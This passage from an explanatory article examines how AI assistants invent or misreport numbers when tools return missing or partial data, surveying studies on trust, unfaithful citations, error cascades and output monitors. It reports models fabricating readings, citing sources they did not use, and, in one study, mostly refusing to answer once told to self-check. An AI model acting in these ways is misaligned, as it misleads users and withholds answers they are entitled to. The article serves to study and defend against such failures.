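|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models' probabilities helped show which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower ratings when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and short ones 34. People may therefore trust an invented river level more if the model adds a paragraph of accurate background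 about the river, which it can easily do.

When the researchers kept only the cases where the model's wording matched its internal probability, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right.

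The models were old and the questions came from trivia and exams, so the exact percentages may not apply to someone reading a river level today. However, an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found a similar weakness when people judged claims with the help of model explanations, retrieved passages or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. People who took longer were hardly more accurate.

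Exactness probably adds to the effect, though Steyvers and colleagues did not compare exact figures with round ones. People usually say "about 3 metres" when they are estimating and "2.87 metres" when they have read the number somewhere. A reader who expects a model to follow the same convention will take 2.87 m for a measurement. But the model may have written two decimals only because figures on gauge pages usually have two.

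Companies have a commercial reason to avoid showing doubt. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some saw answers with coloured highlights marking where the AI was more or less certain. The highlights lowered trust whether they marked high or low certainty. The questions covered subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and few people would approach a river gauge reading the same way. Still, a company that tested such highlights on its users might well decide to remove them.

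### A link to the right page

In the same experiment, by contrast, Li and Aral found that adding reference links raised trust in answers, at least as much when the links were broken or made up. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because checking revealed bad sources or because people who were already suspicious were more likely to check.

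A working link to the right page doesn't show that the number came from that page. Suppose the assistant links to the gauge's page below its figure of 2.87 m. The link is accurate in that the software did fetch the page. A reader who opens it in a browser, which runs the page's script, will see 3.42 m and may conclude that the river has risen since the assistant looked. If the assistant had instead given the flood warning level, 3.80 m, as the current level, the reader could find that number on the page and take it as confirmation.

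A model can also know an answer already and then look for a page to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model answering "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model may cite a document because it took the answer from there, or because the document agrees with what it had memorised. It may also cite a document that only mentions Berlin. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from the question and answer alone whether a model used its source, and examines the model's internal activity instead.

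Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this from outside the model by altering the sources. A small Qwen model answered questions from five passages and had to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. The original source was still there, so the model had no good reason to cite anything else.

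In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

The citation moved in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as one unfaithful citation in seven. This overstates the result, because the test measures how often a few matching words can attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are false. But ordinary pages also contain plenty of matching words. Any river gauge page will match a sentence about river levels, even if the sentence gives the wrong level.

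The researchers repeated the test with three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. The agents did no better overall, and one did slightly worse. Their training rewarded correct answers, so it did little to encourage learning which source to cite.

### How a wrong figure travels

A wrong number is easiest to check while it still looks like a number from the page. Companies often pass one model's output to another, and each step can make the original figure harder to recognise. If a series of models turned the Mill Bridge reading into a flood report, the error might develop as follows.

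| Step | With the invented level | With the true level |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | 2.87 m | 3.42 m |
| Compare with the warning level of 3.80 m | 0.93 m below | 0.38 m below |
| Write the report | "The river is well below its warning level." | "The river is approaching its warning level." |

The subtraction is correct and the sentence follows from it. A reviewer who sees only the report would have no reason to object.

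In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this using four models that worked in sequence to produce financial reports. A "researcher" extracted figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" turned these into a few paragraphs, and a "reviewer" checked the result. Each model after the first received only the previous model's text, so the reviewer could check whether the report was consistent but not whether it matched the filings.

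The study altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each step, GPT-4o searched for suspicious claims without any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Altered figures flagged by GPT-4o | Altered figures flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
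| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came before the review step, as figures became calculations and then prose. In the final reports, neither method caught 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). The writer may have left out some of those figures because it had only 300 to 500 words. But in a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks between steps, 60.7% of the altered figures were still present at the end, and only 18.6% of the reports had none.

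GPT-4o's rates also leave out how many correct figures it flagged, so they may overstate how well it checked figures. Singh and Pawar planted the errors themselves, so the study shows how wrong figures spread but not how often models produce them.

Four other models checked the researcher's output without seeing the sources. Whether they caught an error depended less on its size than on whether the wrong number looked believable. They caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that is 10 points too high can look absurd, but a large company's costs can be wrong by a fifth and still look normal. An invented river level of 2.87 m would be just as hard to spot without seeing the page.

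## Which checks prevent or catch a wrong number

A wrong number is easiest to stop in the tool that fetches the page. The tool that fetches the Mill Bridge page can check for a current reading before it passes the page to the model. Every later check has to detect the error from what the tool returned or from the model's answer.

### Turning a silent failure into an error

Models usually report a failure that comes with an error message, so an obvious remedy is to add a message to failures that lack one. Sethi and colleagues predict that this would reduce fabrication without any change to the model, but they did not test the prediction.

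For the river gauge, a developer could add a rule that a number must follow the words "Current level". If there isn't one, the tool returns this instead of the page:

```json
{
  "status": "error",
  "message": "The page contains no current level. A script loads this value."
}
```

The rule would catch the two dashes and garbled text such as "#Zx!!", but not 342 m, because it is a number. An upper limit of 5.17 m, the record level, would catch it, but would also block a true reading during a record flood, when people need it most. A general page fetcher can't have rules like these, because its developer doesn't know which value the user will ask for.

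An empty result can be correct, as with the audit flags, so the tool should return an error only if the search failed. If the search ran and found nothing, the tool should report that.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests checks at the tool for services that ignore part of a request, like the people search that ignored a limit on company size. The study sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research services. Eleven of them accepted at least one mistake without returning an error, and the worst count was 691 times too large.

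Suppose a user asks a river database how many readings in March were above the flood warning level of 3.80 m. A wrong count would look normal, so SilentGuard, a research tool, sends extra queries to check whether the counts add up.

| Query | Filter works | Service ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| March readings above 3.80 m | 212 | 2,976 |
| March readings not above 3.80 m | 2,764 | 2,976 |
| Sum of these two | 2,976 | 5,952 |
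| All March readings | 2,976 | 2,976 |

The last two rows should match. When they don't, the software has evidence that the service did not apply the filter.

Dip and colleagues then compared ways of acting on that evidence, using seven open models and a catalogue whose faults they had planted.

| What the software did with a failed count | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Passed it on with a warning | 70.1% |
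| Passed it on with a warning, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld it | 1.7% |

The warning alone hardly helped, although the models mentioned it in 40% of the wrong answers they gave after a warning. Adding permission to give no number worked for only some models, with 0% to 59% of answers wrong depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for all seven models. It also worked for three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of runs.

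Another part of the study supports the prediction about error messages, although it tested faulty requests rather than missing values. The researchers gave the seven open models documentation for nine real services with one filter name changed. When the software rejected the unknown name before sending the request, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, presumably because the models then found the right name.

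The adding-up check misses any fault that leaves the sums correct. After finishing the software, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the software on them without a language model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A version that tried to repair bad counts did worse, because it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

### Stating what is missing

A tool that returns part of a file should also give the size of the whole file. For the Mill Bridge file, it could put this line above the data: "Rows 1 to 200 of 10,000, covering 1 to 3 January." That line gives a model a reason not to present 2.31 m as the highest level of the year.

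*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) measured the effect of such wording in a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. A search for documents from 1920 had 4,772 matches, but the tool returned 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results with either the faulty wording or a corrected version.

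| What the faulty wording left out | Unsupported claims, faulty wording | Unsupported claims, corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| That the tool had searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% | 94% |

These cases came from known defects, so the rates don't show how often such errors occur. The corrected wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent from the document, so the added facts may not be the only cause of the improvement.

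The faulty wording also misled models that checked the answers. Three models judged 30 false answers about the first three kinds of omission. They accepted all of them when shown the faulty wording and rejected all of them when shown the corrected wording. Using a second model to check the first helps little if both receive the same incomplete payload.

Systems that search a long document for the best-matching chunks leave out similar information. They rarely report how much relevant text they missed, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*.

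Where a tool cuts off a long result also matters. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied a system for diagnosing computer faults that cut long tool results after a fixed number of characters. The system cut about a third of 11,189 results, and every cut left the data in a broken format. One list survived in 99.3% of the cut results and another in only 4.7%, because the second came later in the text. When the researchers replayed recorded results and cut between rows instead, none broke.

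In a controlled test, the model found the fault in all 15 runs with the bad cuts and in 14 of 15 without them, but it made 28% more tool calls with the cuts. It could find the answer another way. When a user asks for one cell of a spreadsheet, there may be no other way to find it, so the same kind of cut could remove the only copy of the number.

When a tool shortens its output, advice on what to do next may also help. *TurnCost* (2026) found that programming assistants narrowed their request in 76.9% of their next actions when given such advice, compared with 44.0% without it. These figures don't measure whether the final answer was right.

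### A status line before the answer

Developers who can't change a tool can change the system prompt. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction that made the model begin its reply with one of these two lines:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The instruction required the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, such as when it returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. The researchers compared this instruction with two others that told the model to check the payload but did not name a way to report failure.

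| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Added an instruction to check the payload | 6.54% |
| Replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check the payload | 4.51% |
| Added the status line | 0.87% |

The status line reduced dishonest replies from 97 to 6 out of 688. Sethi and colleagues attribute the drop to giving the model a named alternative to answering. That fits how a model writes, because it has to choose between OK and FAILED before it starts a sentence that calls for a number. The list of examples may also have helped, because it closely matched the failures in the test.

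The same instruction worked in the three agent frameworks, though less completely.

| Framework | Dishonest without the line | Dishonest with the line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

The line also lets a simple program detect a failed read by searching for the word FAILED, and stop the reply from reaching a dashboard. More than 99.6% of the replies with that word were honest reports, but 46% to 49% of the replies without it contained a fabrication. Most reads succeed in ordinary use, so a reply without FAILED would be far less likely to contain a fabrication than in this test.

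Every payload in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good value. The instruction would probably also miss some wrong levels at Mill Bridge, because a payload with 342 m or yesterday's 2.95 m contains a number, and the examples in the instruction didn't mention outdated data.

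A general instruction to be honest helps less. Kaynar and colleagues told models to say when data was unavailable and never to fabricate a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction helped most after a visible error, such as a denied permission, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. It did not help with partial results, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

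Dip and colleagues found much the same with wrong counts. Allowing the model to answer "cannot be determined" made almost no difference unless the model also received evidence of a fault. An instruction can change how a model handles a gap only if the model detects the gap.

### Comparing the answer with the payload

Software can also inspect an answer before the user sees it. Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that combines ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once a tool has returned an error, the Monitor can advise the first model during the task, and then it checks the final answer:

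1. Code picks out the main values in the answer. If there are none, the Monitor asks the first model to state its result.
2. If the task needs a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the tools returned and objects if the results differ.
3. For other values, code searches all the tool outputs and objects if none of the values appears there.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

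After an objection, the first model can revise its answer once.

| | No Monitor | Monitor without step 4 | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |

The Monitor's advice during the task probably contributed to these results, so they don't measure the answer checks alone.

The next table applies step 3 to the five wrong answers about Mill Bridge, assuming that each answer contains only one number.

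| Answer | Is the number in the payload? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.87 m (invented) | No | Caught |
| 342 m (damaged on the way) | Yes | Passes |
| 3.80 m (the warning level) | Yes | Passes |
| 2.95 m (from yesterday's copy) | Yes | Passes |
| 0.48 m below the warning level (wrong subtraction) | No | Caught |

The search catches the invented level, but it would also flag the correct difference of 0.38 m, because that number isn't in the payload either. A longer answer with a wrong level could pass if it also included a number from the payload. For example, if the model wrote that the river stood at 2.87 m, below the warning level of 3.80 m, the search might find 3.80 and accept the answer.

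The Monitor as built might not check the Mill Bridge answer, because it starts only after an error and the page arrived without one. To check answers like this, a developer would have to run the search on every answer.

The recalculation in step 2 can't catch errors caused by partial data. In the earlier revenue example, code that adds up the rows the tool returned also gets $32,000, so the wrong total passes. Likewise, adding up the first 200 rows of the gauge file again still gives 1.6 mm of rain. With partial results, the full Monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without step 4 did not reduce it. To catch these totals, the software needs a row count from outside the payload.

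### Checks in a solar cell database

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to collect measurements of perovskite solar cells from scientific papers. Software then searches the text of the PDF for each number and deletes the number if it finds no match. The search allows for differences in format, so an efficiency of 21.3% can match "21.30", "21%" or "0.213".

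This flexibility avoids deleting correct values over a difference in format, but it lets more wrong ones through. If software applied the same rule to river levels, an invented 2.87 m could pass because "3 m" appeared elsewhere on the page.

A second check tests whether the numbers agree with each other. Under standard light, a solar cell's efficiency in per cent is its current density times its voltage times its fill factor, which measures how close the cell comes to its ideal power, divided by 100.

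| | Current density (mA/cm²) | Voltage (V) | Fill factor (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 24.0 | 1.10 | 80 | 21.1 |
| Cell B | 23.0 | 1.05 | 75 | 18.1 |

If the model gives cell A the voltage of cell B, the formula returns 24.0 × 1.05 × 80 / 100, or 20.2%. That differs from the reported 21.1% by more than the permitted 0.2 percentage points, so the software discards the entry. Searching the PDF for each number would not have caught the error, because every number is in the paper. The second check can therefore catch misreadings, which most of the other checks miss.

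In the finished database, 99.6% of the model's tested entries satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of those collected by hand. This comparison favors the model because the software had already discarded most of the model's entries that failed. In a test on 20 papers without these filters, more than 90% of the model's values were correct. Shabih and colleagues don't report how many wrong or right values the filters removed.

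The formula check works only when the source gives several related numbers. If the Mill Bridge page also stated that the river was 0.38 m below its warning level, software could subtract that from the 3.80 m warning level and compare the result with the model's reading to catch an error.

### Numbers with a verified mark

Solatorio proposes checking numbers when they are displayed. With Proof-Carrying Numbers, the data source gives each value an identifier, and the model has to attach that identifier whenever it uses the value. The program that displays the answer uses the identifier to look up the source's value and compares it with the model's number. The program adds a "verified" mark only if the two match, and the model can't add the mark itself.

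For the gauge, a working data source could supply this record:

| Identifier | Measure | Place | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Current level | Mill Bridge | 14:15 today | 3.42 m |

If the model writes 3.42 with the identifier r1, the number gets a mark. If a reading is missing, it has no record, so an invented 2.87 can't get a mark. The invented number still appears on the screen, either unmarked or with a warning, so the protection depends on the reader noticing the missing mark or the warning.

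The developer chooses how closely the model's number has to match the source's. In one of Solatorio's examples, the source gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The program displays a warning if the rule requires an exact match, but would accept 5.69% if the rule allowed rounding to two decimals. For a drug dose, an exact match may be worth the extra warnings.

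The mark shows that the number matches a record, but the sentence around it may still be wrong. If the warning level had its own identifier, the model could write "the current level is 3.80 m", attach that identifier and get a mark. A reader would have to open the details to find that 3.80 m is the warning level. The basic version also doesn't cover calculated values such as 0.38 m, and it needs a source that supplies identifiers, which ordinary web pages and PDFs don't. Solatorio proves that the program can't mark a number without a matching record but doesn't measure how many errors this would prevent in practice.

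*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a similar exact-match check on explanations of credit card recommendations. In 150 explanations by each model, the check flagged 388 number errors for GPT-4o mini and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the 388 were correct values in another format, such as 2400.0 where the source had 2400.00. The check covered only the numbers the model had listed separately, so it could miss a wrong number in the text.

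### What the checks cost

Withholding doubtful values leaves more questions unanswered. Dip and colleagues estimate what would happen if a quarter of the tasks in their test had a silent fault. Their rates work out to about these numbers per 100 questions:

| | No check | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 65 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| No answer | 10 | 33 |

The check removes about 20 wrong answers along with three right ones, which is worthwhile for most uses. If faults were rarer, it would remove fewer wrong answers.

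Leaving the check to the model can reduce correct answers far more. When the researchers told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the extra queries themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But on tasks with no fault, correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

A checking model can also reject correct answers. An early version of the Monitor used a model to judge whether each answer was fabricated, and that model rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checking to code. Their code still rejected some correct answers when a task needed another step after calculating the total, such as a currency conversion.

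Checks can also break the program that receives the answer. A dashboard that expects a number may stop working if the reply begins with a status line or the tool returns an error. The developer has to remove the status line, allow an empty value in the schema and decide how the dashboard shows a missing reading. Leaving a gap in the graph is better than plotting an invented value.

The checks differ widely in how long they take. Searching a payload for a number takes almost no time. SilentGuard needs extra queries to the data service but no extra model. Runs with a fault took 18.9 seconds on average with SilentGuard, compared with 47.2 seconds with a judging model. The Monitor called its second model 6.4 times per task on average, while the first model took 11 steps.

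### What a user can check

Automated checks mostly catch the errors their developers expected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed eight weeks of silent failures in one working system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, although they stopped 87% from happening again. Having a person read the output was the most effective way to detect failures.

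A user who can't see the payload can ask for the exact line that contains the number, for example, "Copy the line with the current level. If there isn't one, tell me." At Mill Bridge, an accurate copy would be "Current level: -- m", which shows that the reading is missing. If the model had confused the current level with the flood warning level, the copied line would be "Flood warning level: 3.80 m", and the user could see the mistake.

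A user who asks the model to quote the line containing a number should then search the page for that line, because a model can invent a quotation too. Models do seem able to reply that they have no quotation to give, since GPT-5.5 invented none in the test with missing phone transcripts. None of these studies measured how much asking for the source line reduces wrong numbers.

With a spreadsheet or CSV file, the user can ask the assistant to run code that prints the relevant row and the size of the file. For the highest level at Mill Bridge, the code could be:

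```python
import pandas as pd

data = pd.read_csv("mill_bridge.csv")
print("Rows:", len(data))
print("First and last time:", data["time"].iloc[0], data["time"].iloc[-1])
print("Missing levels:", data["level_m"].isna().sum())
print(data.loc[data["level_m"].idxmax()])
```

On the full file, the code prints a count of 10,000 rows, a last reading in mid-April and the row with the maximum, 4.66 m on 9 March. If the code had received only the first 200 rows, it would print a count of 200 and a last reading on 3 January. The user can catch this by comparing the row count with that of the original file. Printing the whole row also exposes a false maximum, such as a sensor's error code of 99.99.

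The user should read the code's output rather than the assistant's description of it, because models have named a tool as their source without making a valid call to it. For a calculation, the user can also ask for the inputs and check the result against them. If the assistant gives 3.80 minus 3.42 as 0.48, for example, the user can see within a few seconds that the answer is 0.38.

The most direct check is to open the page in a browser and confirm that the label, unit and time of the reading match the question. For a single live reading, this is quicker than asking the assistant and then checking its answer.
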